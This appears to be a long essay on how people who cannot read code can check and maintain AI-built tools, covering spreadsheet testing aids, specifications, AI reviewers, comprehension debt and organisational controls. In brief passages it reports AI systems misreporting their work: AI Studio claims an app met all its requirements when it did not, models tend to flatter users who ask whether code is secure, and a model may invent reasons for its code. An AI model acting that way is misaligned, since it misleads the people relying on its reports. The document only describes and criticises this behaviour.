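*Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) reports two controlled experiments in which people using the colors tested more of the spreadsheet with less repetition and changed it correctly more often. Most participants in the group's studies were business students. In a smaller study of 12 people, listed in Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, the six who had Help Me Test were much better at modifying a spreadsheet. They tried their own values first and pressed the button when they got stuck.

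A blue border means only that the author approved some values. The border turns blue even if she ticks a wrong one. If she forgets a rule, there is no formula for it, so no red border marks the omission.

The same researchers let spreadsheet authors put limits on values. In a payroll spreadsheet, an author might say that each day's hours must be between 0 and 8. The computer carries these limits through the formulas, so five such days give a weekly total between 0 and 40. If the formula mistakenly counts Tuesday twice, the range becomes 0 to 48. This conflicts with the limit of 40 that the author set separately for the week, and the spreadsheet circles the conflict in red even if the current total looks reasonable. Cook and colleagues point out that Excel's data validation only checks what people enter, so it doesn't check formulas this way.

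In an experiment with 59 end users, Burnett, Cook and Pendse found that limits were associated with greater correctness and efficiency. The researchers had written the limits in advance, so users were spared much of the work. To get people to write their own, they had Help Me Test suggest deliberately bad limits, such as −1 to 0 hours on a Monday, hoping surprised users would correct them. In a follow-up study, many users corrected the limits quite accurately.

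Limits miss any wrong answer that falls inside them. A holiday payment of £500 looks reasonable even when the right answer is £600. People who build tools with AI can still ask for limits, but they should then try to get around them. The school-trips app, for example, enforced its birth-date rule only in the pop-up calendar and accepted anything a user typed.

The colored borders are harder to transfer because most apps don't show their intermediate results in cells. The closest equivalent is a coverage report, which gives the share of a program's lines that ran during testing. An author can understand that percentage without reading the code, but a paper test can run a line without checking its result.

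### Showing the code in readable form

Another approach is to translate the code into something the author can read. Ordinary explanations don't seem to be enough, since Virk and Liu's participants did not consistently catch any flaw. Virk and Liu suggest that other representations may help people judge more reliably.

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested an influential early method, grounded abstraction matching, in Excel. Suppose a user has a table of astronauts, with their hours in space and a list of their missions separated by commas. She asks for the average mission length, and an AI writes code that she never sees. Fixed rules then turn that code into a list of steps in plain English, which she can edit and send back as a new request. One step divides the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. That label marks Space Shuttle flights,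 so the code leaves out all other missions. She can change the step to divide by the number of commas plus 1.

In a trial with 24 people, half saw these steps and half got general help with writing requests. Everyone finished all three tasks, and the difference in time was not significant. Those who saw the steps were better at recognizing a partly correct answer and building on it. But because everyone succeeded, the trial can't show whether the steps stop people from accepting wrong answers. The steps were also an imperfect record, since when the researchers sent them back to the AI, the new code gave the same output only about 85% of the time.

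The method may also work less well for larger programs. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) points out that spreadsheet users can judge the output directly, but people have to run or read software made of many files to see what it does.

ColDeco, another tool from 2023, splits a calculation into helper columns so the user can see which step goes wrong. *Co-audit* (2023) gives the example of a formula that abbreviates people's names, where one helper column combines the first and middle initials and has a description in plain language. The tool also summarizes rows that may need a closer look. ColDeco's developers tested it on 24 people, most of whom had programming experience. The participants liked the helper columns but weren't more accurate with them. On one of the harder tasks, six of the 12 people with helper columns misjudged the formula, compared with three of the 12 without,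 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Newer tools have to explain a long series of actions by an AI agent. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or a calculation. It explains the step and shows the formula, and the user can make corrections before the next step. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used PISTA for one task and an ordinary agent for another.

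| Average result | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed per session, by the user or the tool | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in the user's explanation of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Only the last of these differences is clearly more than chance. People who followed the steps understood the work better, but their results were hardly any better. They also trusted PISTA more, and one said that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. That is worrying because about half the subtasks were still not right. Their better understanding still matters for accountability, because an author who has followed each step can at least explain what her tool does.

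Other tools ask for the author's judgment before they build anything. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a Plan Mode for Excel that asks questions and then presents a plan of up to seven short steps. The 24 participants answered 88 of its 99 questions and mostly preferred it to an agent that started work immediately. But only 10 of them changed the first plan, and the finished workbooks differed little.

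I find the requirements people stated more informative. They gave about as many new requirements with Plan Mode (6.5) as without it (6.4), but gave more of them before the agent started editing. The questions drew out extra detail, but nothing suggests they reminded people of rules they would otherwise have forgotten. The study couldn't measure errors because its tasks, such as planning a personal budget or a vacation, had no single right answer. Microsoft has since added Plan Mode to Excel's Copilot.

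### Written specifications

Unlike a plan, which usually disappears once the work is done, a written specification can last as long as the tool. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a way of working in which the specification, not the code, is the authoritative account of what the software should do. A team can follow it at three levels of rigor: write the specification before the code and then leave it alone, keep it up to date as the code changes, or edit only the specification and have AI regenerate the code.

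The main advantage of a specification for an author who can't read code is that she can check it herself. The HR officer would notice a sentence saying that the tool averages the last 12 calendar weeks. She would be less likely to notice a missing rule about access, but a specification can include security rules that someone else wrote. Alenezi cites a reported 73% reduction in security defects when fixed rules of this kind governed what the AI produced. However, the figure comes from professional software development, and Alenezi collected no new data. Alenezi also accepts that writing and maintaining a specification may not be worth the effort for simple projects.

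The code may not follow the specification, so the author still needs tests. In Bucharest, AI Studio reported that the app met all the specified requirements when it did not.

Some researchers are trying to tie readable descriptions more closely to the code. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) generates documentation meant to be equivalent to the code, and participants found it more helpful than the original documentation for understanding and changing programs. They averaged about three years of Python experience, so the result is weak evidence about people who have none. Chakraborty, Mittermaier and Michael (2026), in *The Case for Vibe Modeling*, propose simple diagrams as a step between the prompt and the code. Six of the seven students who answered the question expected the diagrams to help them understand AI-written code, but they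 were judging hypothetical scenarios.

### Scanners and AI reviewers

An automated scanner searches code for known patterns of mistakes, such as a password written into the program or an outdated component with a published vulnerability. The author only has to run it. But a scanner can't check whether the program follows the handbook in skipping unpaid weeks, or whether it shows records only to the employees allowed to see them. Auditing software had the same weakness in the 2010 spreadsheet test. Scanners also raise false alarms, which an author who can't read code will struggle to identify.

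An AI reviewer can do more, because it can compare the code with a description of its purpose. In the 2026 audit of deployed applications by Deng and colleagues, AI agents did most of the searching. After merging duplicates and removing faults that AI hadn't introduced, the researchers confirmed only 56% of the agents' reports. Some of the others may have been real faults that were hard to trigger, but an author who received the unfiltered list would have been unsure about nearly half of it.

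The reports became much more reliable after another agent tried to trigger each fault on the live site. The researchers confirmed 92% of the reports that remained after this step. The audit also seems to have missed little, but it examined every application four times with detailed security instructions, so asking a chatbot once whether an app is secure would probably find less.

This suggests that authors who can't read code could ask the reviewer for a demonstration they can repeat themselves. The HR officer, for example, could ask for steps to try with two test accounts, such as "log in as Ana, open this address, and you will see Ben's pay". If she sees Ben's pay, the fault is real. If she doesn't, that attack failed, but others might work.

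The reviewing AI may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Models are trained on much of the same public code, so neither may flag a bad habit that is common there. The reviewer also reads the first AI's comments and tests, which can make a misunderstanding look like the intended behavior. If nobody has given either AI the handbook, neither has the rule that unpaid weeks don't count.

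*Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) warns that AI-written tests may be as flawed as the code they check, and recommends comparing AI output with standards that people have verified. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) argues that AI-written tests are valuable only if someone reviews them. Yet *The Kitchen Loop* cites a finding that 10% of practitioners who use AI to generate code have the same AI check it. Having another company's model check the code, in a new conversation and with the handbook attached, should remove some of the shared blind spots, though it is unclear how many.

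### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. The proof is a mathematical argument that the code meets a precisely stated requirement. A program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the software's author doesn't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it. According to Alenezi, older methods of generating programs from specifications could guarantee correctness, but they struggled with large programs and with expressing what people wanted, two things language models do well.

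The guarantee covers only the stated requirement, and it assumes that the checker works and that the proof describes the real system accurately. If the requirement wrongly says that holiday pay equals the total for the last 12 calendar weeks divided by 12, the faulty calculator meets it, and a correct proof would confirm that. A requirement can also be true but too weak. For example, a calculator that always answers £0 meets the requirement that holiday pay is never negative.

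Someone who knows the handbook therefore has to judge the requirement. The HR officer knows the handbook, but she may find a formal requirement as hard to read as code. She could ask what the requirement implies for particular employees, much as she tested the tool. If the requirement gives £500 to someone with two unpaid weeks, it is wrong, even if the proof is sound.

Proof could also deal with the access fault, which her pay tests could never find. The rule to prove would be that the server sends an employee's record only to that employee or to HR. A proof could cover every request, including ones no tester would think of, but only if somebody had thought to state that rule.

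## How comprehension debt builds up

Comprehension debt is the gap between the software in use and what people understand of it. It can widen for years while every tool keeps working. Even a tool that passes every check at launch will need changes, though. The rules behind it may change, its data may arrive in a new format, or a user may find a fault. Someone must then understand the tool well enough to change it safely.

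### A program as a theory

In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program is both its source code and a theory in the minds of its builders, who know what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how to change it. In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. People may still run a dead program and get useful results from it. They notice that it is dead when somebody asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

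Naur was writing about programs that somebody had once understood, but AI makes it easy to create programs that nobody ever has. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term "comprehension debt" to Jason Gorman of the company Codemanship, who applied it to teams that "produce code faster than they can understand it". The term was in use by early November 2025, when jduncan (2025) quoted Gorman's definition in a blog post.

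In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, applies Naur's idea to AI-written code and calls the problem "cognitive debt". Her main example is a student team from an entrepreneurship course she taught. After seven or eight weeks of fast work, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey first told this story in a February 2026 blog post, which brought the term to a wide audience. The example is a single anecdote, and she doesn't report how much of the team's code AI had written.

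A month later, the software engineer Addy Osmani published another influential account. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) describes a growing gap between the amount of code in a system and the amount that any person genuinely understands. Osmani mainly worries that managers can't see the gap, because test results and the usual measures of a team's output can look excellent while understanding declines.

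Storey reserves "comprehension debt" for what individual developers fail to understand and "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding, but Ahmad uses "comprehension debt" for teams. Other researchers use "cognitive debt" for a decline in a person's mental effort or skill.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful definition of debt for accountability, comparing the understanding people have with the understanding they need for present or future work. By this definition, a tool that somebody uses once and deletes creates almost no debt, even if nobody ever read its code. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) makes the related point that a person can delegate a great deal to AI and have little debt, while one critical component that nobody understands can create a lot.

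### Technical, comprehension and intent debt

Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt by where they lie. The examples below use the HR officer's holiday-pay calculator and assume the firm decided to exclude overtime from holiday pay.

| Kind | Where it lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | In the code | The averaging rule appears in three places, so anyone who changes it has to find all three |
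| Comprehension debt | In people | Nobody remembers that the calculator reads a pay file that a colleague exports every Friday |
| Intent debt | In missing or outdated records | Nobody wrote down that the firm leaves out overtime, or why |

The three kinds of debt can make each other worse. A newcomer who can't find out why the calculator leaves out overtime may wrongly add it. People who don't understand a program tend to make clumsy changes, which make the code harder for the next person to understand. But the debts don't always grow together. Storey expects AI to get better at tidying code, so technical debt could shrink while the other two grow. Ahmad points out that a program can be in good technical condition and pass all its tests while its developers have little idea how it works. A scanner can't detect this gap in the developers' knowledge.

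Intent debt is the hardest to fix. A programmer can tidy messy code at any time, and can usually work out how an unfamiliar program behaves by reading and running it. But if the payroll manager who decided to leave out overtime has retired, the reason may be lost for good. Storey therefore recommends recording the reason for a decision when making it.

### How the gap grows

Ahmad's study shows how the debt can start. It draws on 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building apps with features such as mood tracking and step counting. Some students pasted a whole layout file into ChatGPT, described the arrangement they wanted and used the file it returned. This worked until they needed to change the result, when one student "had a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax".

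Ahmad also reports that many students turned to AI because they lacked the knowledge they needed to check its output, and that relying on it gave them fewer chances to learn. Telling such students to verify the output doesn't help much. Others avoided this problem by asking the AI for explanations, or by rewriting its code until they understood it. The diaries can't show how common either pattern was or how much the students understood, since Ahmad didn't test them.

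Later changes add to the code that nobody has read. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. One recalled that a week's changes used to come to a few hundred lines. Now they could come to 10,000 or 20,000, and people had started to give up reading them. The agents also tended to add new code on top of the old instead of reorganizing it. One interviewee found the same thousand lines in two places, next to a function that nothing used. Anyone who wanted to understand the program had to read both versions to learn which one mattered.

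Osmani thinks comprehension debt usually builds up without anyone deciding to let it. Lyu and colleagues define it as understanding that people knowingly postpone, and one of their interviewees admitted knowing there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code". Both are probably right, because a developer knows when they skip a review, but a whole team can stop understanding its software without anyone deciding that it should.

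When unread code fails, the easiest response is to ask the AI to repair it. One interviewee described a team that did this routinely because people could no longer understand the code. They gave the AI the bug, had it find and fix the cause, and ran regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. The repair may be good, but the team learns little from it, and the program now contains another change that nobody has read.

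Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 80 people who build coding agents. A small majority, 53.9%, rated returning maintenance to AI as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the survey. These ratings are opinions, not measured results.

The reasons behind the code are easy to lose. According to one source reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues, "The codebase persists. The justification does not." According to another, a senior engineer who leaves a company still leaves notes and messages behind, whereas the knowledge in an AI conversation is gone when the conversation ends. This is a little too pessimistic, because many AI tools keep old conversations and an organization could save them. But someone has to save them, and a saved conversation won't explain choices the AI made without discussing them.

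In the last step, people leave. Storey lists warning signs, such as a system that only one or two people understand. Many tools made by non-programmers start out this way, because only the author knows much about them.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these losses add up. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose an organization adds *A* new tools a month and somebody understands a fraction *r* of them at first. Each month, the organization loses its understanding of a fraction *f* of the tools it understood, because people forget or leave. If *U*(*t*) is the number of understood tools after *t* months, then

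*U*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *f*)*U*(*t*) + *rA*

Starting from no tools, this gives

*U*(*t*) = (*rA*/*f*) × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*)

With 10 new tools a month, half of them understood at first and 5% of that understanding lost each month, the results are as follows:

| Months | Tools in use | Tools understood | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 46 | 38% |
| 24 | 240 | 71 | 30% |
| 36 | 360 | 84 | 23% |
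| 60 | 600 | 95 | 16% |

The number of understood tools cannot exceed 100. At 100, people would forget five tools a month (5%), as many as they newly understand. The number of tools in use has no such limit, so the share understood keeps falling.

If the pace doubles to 20 tools a month, the share of tools that someone understands after three years stays at 23%, but the number that nobody understands doubles from 276 to 552. In practice the share would probably fall too, because people in a hurry understand less of what they make.

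Making sure that somebody understands every new tool (*r* = 1) would raise the total after three years from 84 to 168. Halving the rate of forgetting instead would raise it only to 120. Both changes would raise the eventual limit to 200, but the total would approach that limit more slowly with slower forgetting. The organization could also retire tools it no longer needs, which would reduce the gap without anyone learning anything.

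The model is crude because it treats understanding as all or nothing and spreads losses evenly over time. In practice, an organization may lose its understanding of 30 tools in one day when one author resigns. The model also gives a lunch-order form the same weight as a payroll calculator. An organization could reasonably accept understanding a low share of its tools if it knew that the 84 it understood included all the important ones.

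### Experiments on AI-written code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of self-written and AI-written code. Its 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew Java. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three pieces, using ready-made code for the third, and asked the participants without warning to find them.

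| Average result | Self-written code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants found 11% more of the faults in code they had written themselves, a difference of 8.5 percentage points, and took 20% less time. They also did much better with their AI-assisted code than with unseen code, so prompting an AI and checking its answers seems to teach people something about the resulting code.

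On these small tasks, using AI saved about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for faults. But participants also missed more faults when they used AI, and they didn't obviously use the saved time to test more. One said of an AI-written solution, "That's a problem for my future self."

After accounting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimate that participants needed 22% less time per fault in their own code, but the plausible range runs from 1% to 38%. Memory may explain much of the difference. Participants said they recognized 59% of the faults they found in self-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. Memory fades, so the advantage might be smaller a few months later. But it might be larger in a big program, where working everything out afresh takes much longer.

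In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Afterward, the students answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets shown in the questions. Then everyone had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot.

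Students with the agent built better pages in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Those who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to do worst. Among agent users, prior skill made little difference to how well the pages worked but a big difference to how well the students understood them. A manager therefore can't infer from a working tool that its author understands it.

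The agent's effect on later work is less clear. Agent users did slightly better than the others at adding features, partly because they started from more complete pages. The advantage reversed when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, but that adjustment is hard to interpret because the agent itself had improved the first version. Agent users were also not clearly worse at predicting how the page would behave if a piece of code changed, which is arguably the closest of the four question types to maintenance. The questions they did worse on included which functions their code contained, which a programmer can normally look up.

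An experiment by Shen and Tamkin tested people's learning rather than knowledge of their own code. According to Osmani, 52 software engineers worked with a programming library they hadn't used before. Those with AI assistance took about as long as those without it, but scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67%. Osmani also reports that people who delegated the coding to AI scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%. If people chose their own approach, however, the more curious or knowledgeable ones may simply have asked better questions.

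Two smaller studies, both described by Oertel and colleagues, found no overall difference in comprehension. In one, Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing program. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance but not their understanding, although people who checked its work tended to understand more. In the other, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference among 21 people with and without AI. Those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned. Studies this small could easily miss a moderate effect, so they don't contradict the larger ones.

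Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that people understand less of the code they delegate, and that staying involved can reduce the loss. This is evidence about the model's *r*, the share of code that people understand at first. The experiments tested people soon after the work, so they don't estimate *f*, the rate at which understanding disappears over months of normal work.

### What practitioners report

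For longer periods, most of the evidence is testimony. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, including 58 articles by practitioners and 11 by companies. The sources link the debt to the speed of AI code generation, pressure to deliver and overloaded reviewers. They describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and newcomers who can't get an explanation from anyone. One source contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands a system with "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody does.

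These accounts make the problem believable but can't show how common it is, because people who still understand their software rarely write articles to say so. The sources also influenced each other. More of them appeared in March 2026 than in any other month, just after Storey's blog post. Storey is also a co-author of the review. The team tried to limit this influence by leaving out articles that only repeated her position, and it deliberately gives no figures for how often each complaint came up.

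Experienced programmers can run into the problem even when they work alone. Willison (2026) tried adding whole features by prompting, without reviewing the code, and found that it worked surprisingly well. But as he lost track of what his projects could do and how they worked, each new feature became harder to reason about, and he could no longer decide confidently what to do next.

### When the author never could read the code

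Unlike Willison, who had an understanding to lose, the HR officer never understood the code of her holiday-pay calculator, so her comprehension debt in the code is total from the first day. In the model, *r* is zero for code, and how fast she forgets makes no difference. The experiments don't apply to her directly, because they measured how much understanding programmers give up by using AI, and every participant could program to some extent.

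Her comprehension debt is total, but her firm's may be smaller. Storey emphasizes that no single person has to understand a whole system as long as the team understands enough of it between them. If an engineer at the firm has read the calculator's code and remembers it, the firm can still change it safely. A small school without an engineer has nobody to provide that understanding.

She still knows the calculator's purpose, which is to apply the handbook's rule about the last 12 paid weeks. She may also know its limits, for example that the firm doesn't use it for people who are leaving. If she writes these down, a successor can tell whether an odd result is a fault or a deliberate exception. The six tests she ran earlier are also worth keeping, because they record what the tool should do and anyone can run them again.

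She can also know where its data comes from. Suppose the calculator reads a file from the payroll system in which a blank means the employee had no pay that week. If the payroll supplier starts writing a zero instead, the calculator might count that week as paid and lower the average. She can prevent this without reading code, but she has to know that the file exists, what a blank means in it, and who can warn her before the format changes.

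The calculator may depend on a database service that stops working when a credit card expires, and other people may depend on the calculator. A payroll clerk, for example, may copy its results into another spreadsheet every month, spreading any wrong figure to people who have never heard of the calculator. The author may not know about all of these connections, since the AI could have chosen the database and the clerk may never have mentioned the spreadsheet. She can ask the AI to list every outside service the calculator uses and every file it reads, and ask her colleagues what they do with the results.

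This knowledge can also disappear if she leaves without recording it. Her firm will then have a tool whose code nobody has read and whose purpose people have to guess. Somebody may keep it running only because they are afraid of what would stop working without it.

### Whether AI can explain or rewrite the code later

A good objection to this is that understanding has become easy to acquire. In *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, Phoenix (2026) writes, "Debt you can refinance at zero percent is not really debt." He agrees with Osmani that the gap is growing but thinks people should make understanding easy to regenerate instead of trying to keep more of it in their heads.

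Waiting to understand code until it needs a change can save time. Suppose a tool takes an hour to understand properly when it is new, and only one tool in ten ever needs a change. Understanding all ten in advance takes ten hours. Waiting saves time if somebody can later understand the one that needs a change in less than ten hours, and an AI may be able to explain it in minutes. Waiting is a worse idea for a tool that, if it breaks, has to be working again by the end of the day.

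The best evidence for the objection is an experiment reported in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting programs without AI. The new participants were about as fast, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the previous developer had used AI.

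This is good evidence that AI assistance didn't make the code harder for a new developer to take over. But nobody in the second phase had seen the code before, so the experiment couldn't measure what the first developers had failed to learn. In Storey's terms, it tested for technical debt, and Borg and colleagues leave cognitive debt to future research. They also ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and agents leave programmers much less code to write.

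Unfamiliar code is also harder to work on. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people took about twice as long to look for faults in unseen code as in their own, and found fewer of them. They had no AI help in that part of the experiment, and it might have narrowed the gap. In the study by He and colleagues, the gain in output at their company was barely present in its older code collections. This may mean that AI doesn't remove the difficulty of working on old code, although the older collections may differ from the newer ones in many other ways.

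An AI can explain only what it has access to. If asked about the holiday-pay calculator, it could correctly report that the code leaves out overtime, but not that a payroll manager decided this in a meeting three years ago, unless someone had written that down. One interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues said that a developer who wonders why some code looks odd can ask whoever wrote it, "but the model has no way to ask". The model might also invent a plausible reason, and an author who can't read code would have trouble telling it from a real one.

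A more radical version of the objection is that teams need not preserve the code at all. One interviewee proposed this to Lyu and colleagues, who use the term "regenerative software" for it. The team keeps the specification, the tests and the infrastructure, and has an AI write the program again whenever it needs to change. In the survey, 67.1% rated this as effective. Storey also suggests having an AI rebuild a feature as one way to restore a team's understanding of it.

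This ought to suit authors who can't read code, because they can understand the things they would have to preserve. But Osmani argues that no specification settles every detail, so two engineers working from the same one will produce programs that behave differently. A new holiday-pay calculator might round each week's pay to the nearest penny when the old one rounded only the final figure, and the payroll clerk's totals would stop matching. Security can also vary from one version to the next, as it did when Deng and colleagues repeated the same request.

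Regenerating code therefore makes comprehension debt in the code matter less and intent debt matter more. If nobody recorded that the firm leaves out overtime, the AI may include it in the next version. The new calculator could pass all six of the HR officer's tests, since none of them involves overtime, and then overpay everyone who worked extra hours.

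## Review duties an organization can impose

The HR officer's firm could avoid that overpayment by requiring her to write down what the calculator leaves out, and why. Long before AI could write code, organizations imposed duties like this on people who built their own tools. There is little evidence about which duties work.

### Earlier rules for spreadsheets, models and low-code apps

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires managers of listed companies to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also assess them. The Act doesn't mention spreadsheets, but many companies used them to prepare their accounts, so the controls had to cover spreadsheets too. Typical controls include a list of the spreadsheets that feed the accounts, restrictions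 on who can edit them, a record of changes, and a check by a second person.

It is hard to tell whether this reduced errors. Five years after the Act, some of the worst spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues audited came from a financial firm's tax calculations, but the Act may not have covered the firm, and there was no earlier audit to compare. A company could easily follow such rules and still have wrong formulas, because a second signature shows only that somebody was supposed to check them.

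Bank supervisors have written more detailed guidance, mainly for models, which are complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. In April 2011, US supervisors issued SR 11-7, which asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and have independent experts validate them. The following year, JPMorgan was using its faulty Value at Risk spreadsheet, which had untested components. We can't count the failures SR 11-7 prevented, but it didn't stop a large bank from making an elementary mistake in an important model.

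The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still recommends that banks keep an inventory of their models, state each model's purpose clearly, and validate each model, generally before first use. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

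The new guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A holiday-pay calculator would therefore be excluded, even if thousands of a bank's employees relied on it. The guidance also excludes generative AI models, but a model that forecasts loan losses would presumably still be covered if an AI had written its code, because the definition depends on the method and not on who wrote it. According to KPMG, the supervisors plan to request information about banks' AI models, including generative ones.

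The UK's equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It makes a senior manager responsible for model risk. The regulator also asks banks to consider applying some of the same controls to complex rule-based calculations that affect important decisions, so SS1/23 comes closer than the US guidance to covering user-built tools. It is too recent for there to be much evidence of how well it works.

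Companies that adopted low-code platforms often set up a central team to govern them. These teams typically keep a list of apps, give beginners a separate place to experiment, and decide which data sources an app may combine. For example, an administrator of Microsoft's platform can stop an app from connecting to both the company's customer records and a public service. The Power Apps exposures show the risk of relying on a team's review alone, since security reviews missed a problem that a safer default setting could have prevented.

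### Advice from Canada and the UK

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) is for anyone in an organization who uses or oversees vibe coding. Its main principle is that organizations should require more review, testing and approval for riskier code. A prototype or internal tool that uses no sensitive data is low risk, while a login tool that handles passwords or personal information, or supports critical infrastructure, is high risk. The Centre accepts that people with limited programming experience can build projects with AI, but says that secure and reliable software still takes technical expertise.

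The Centre also warns about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. An author who asks "This is secure now, isn't it?" invites the answer yes. The Centre recommends asking questions that don't suggest a preferred answer. An author who can't read code can easily follow this advice, but it doesn't give her a way to check the answer.

In March 2026 Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged security professionals to "seize the disruptive vibe coding opportunity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. On the same day Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in a blog post that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organizations.

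The two views are compatible because the NCSC isn't satisfied with human-written software either. IT Pro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* cites NCSC research that found that defects per line of code have stayed about the same while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. The total number of defects therefore doubles at about the same rate. Horne and Chismon hope that well-designed AI tools will do better than people have.

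Chismon suggests six safeguards:

- AI tools that write secure code by default
- evidence of where a model came from
- AI review of all code, whether a person or an AI wrote it
- fixed rules that limit what code can do
- hosting platforms that contain bad code
- automation of routine work such as tests and documentation

The fixed rules and the hosting platforms matter most for authors who can't read code, because they work even if nobody notices a fault. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC is interested in platforms that would protect data with built-in controls. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, likewise argues that human judgment should not be the only control.

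A platform can stop a faulty holiday-pay calculator from showing one employee's record to another, but it can't detect that the calculator divides by the wrong number of weeks. The Canadian approach of requiring more testing and approval is better suited to that kind of mistake, so an organization needs both.

The Record reports that the NCSC also expects companies to replace some of the software they rent with "bespoke enough" tools of their own. A company that does this saves the subscription fee but takes over maintenance and security work that the supplier used to do. If the new tool's author can't read its code, somebody else will have to do much of that work.

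### Duties and the failures they address

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, points out that companies built their security programs on the assumption that skilled engineers develop software in a structured process. An HR officer who builds a calculator for work doesn't go through that process. The duties an organization imposes therefore have to cover any tool that people use for work, however it was built. Infosecurity Magazine offers security managers a checklist of many such duties, based on expert interviews and existing guidelines, including one from a security vendor. The checklist is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

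An inventory lists the tools in use, so an organization that discovers a fault in one can more easily find the others that share it. Suppose an engineer learns that an AI tool has been creating databases without access rules, as happened at Moltbook. She can look up every app that uses the same database service and check them all that day. The Federal Reserve similarly warns that banks' models can fail together if they rely on the same data or assumptions. An entry should take only a few minutes to write, because people won't bother if it takes longer.

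Every entry should name a tool owner, who must answer for the tool while it is in use. Otherwise everyone can assume that somebody else is looking after it. Some evidence suggests that feeling responsible changes behavior. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

The owner needs the authority to switch the tool off and a way to get it repaired, but doesn't have to be its author. The head of HR may therefore be a better owner for the calculator than the officer who made it. If neither can read code, the entry should also name an engineer who has agreed to help, because otherwise the owner could be blamed for faults she has no way to get repaired.

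A written statement of what the tool is and is not for helps prevent people from using a sound tool for the wrong job. For example, a colleague might use the holiday-pay calculator to work out redundancy pay, which follows different rules. The Federal Reserve recommends considering further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use, but nobody can recognize a new use unless someone has recorded the original one.

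Limits on data and permissions reduce the damage from faults nobody caught. If the calculator can read the weekly pay file but can't change it, no mistake in its code can corrupt the payroll records. If the database lets each employee read only their own record, a missing check in the app won't expose anyone else's. An engineer may have to set up these limits, but can often do so once for many tools.

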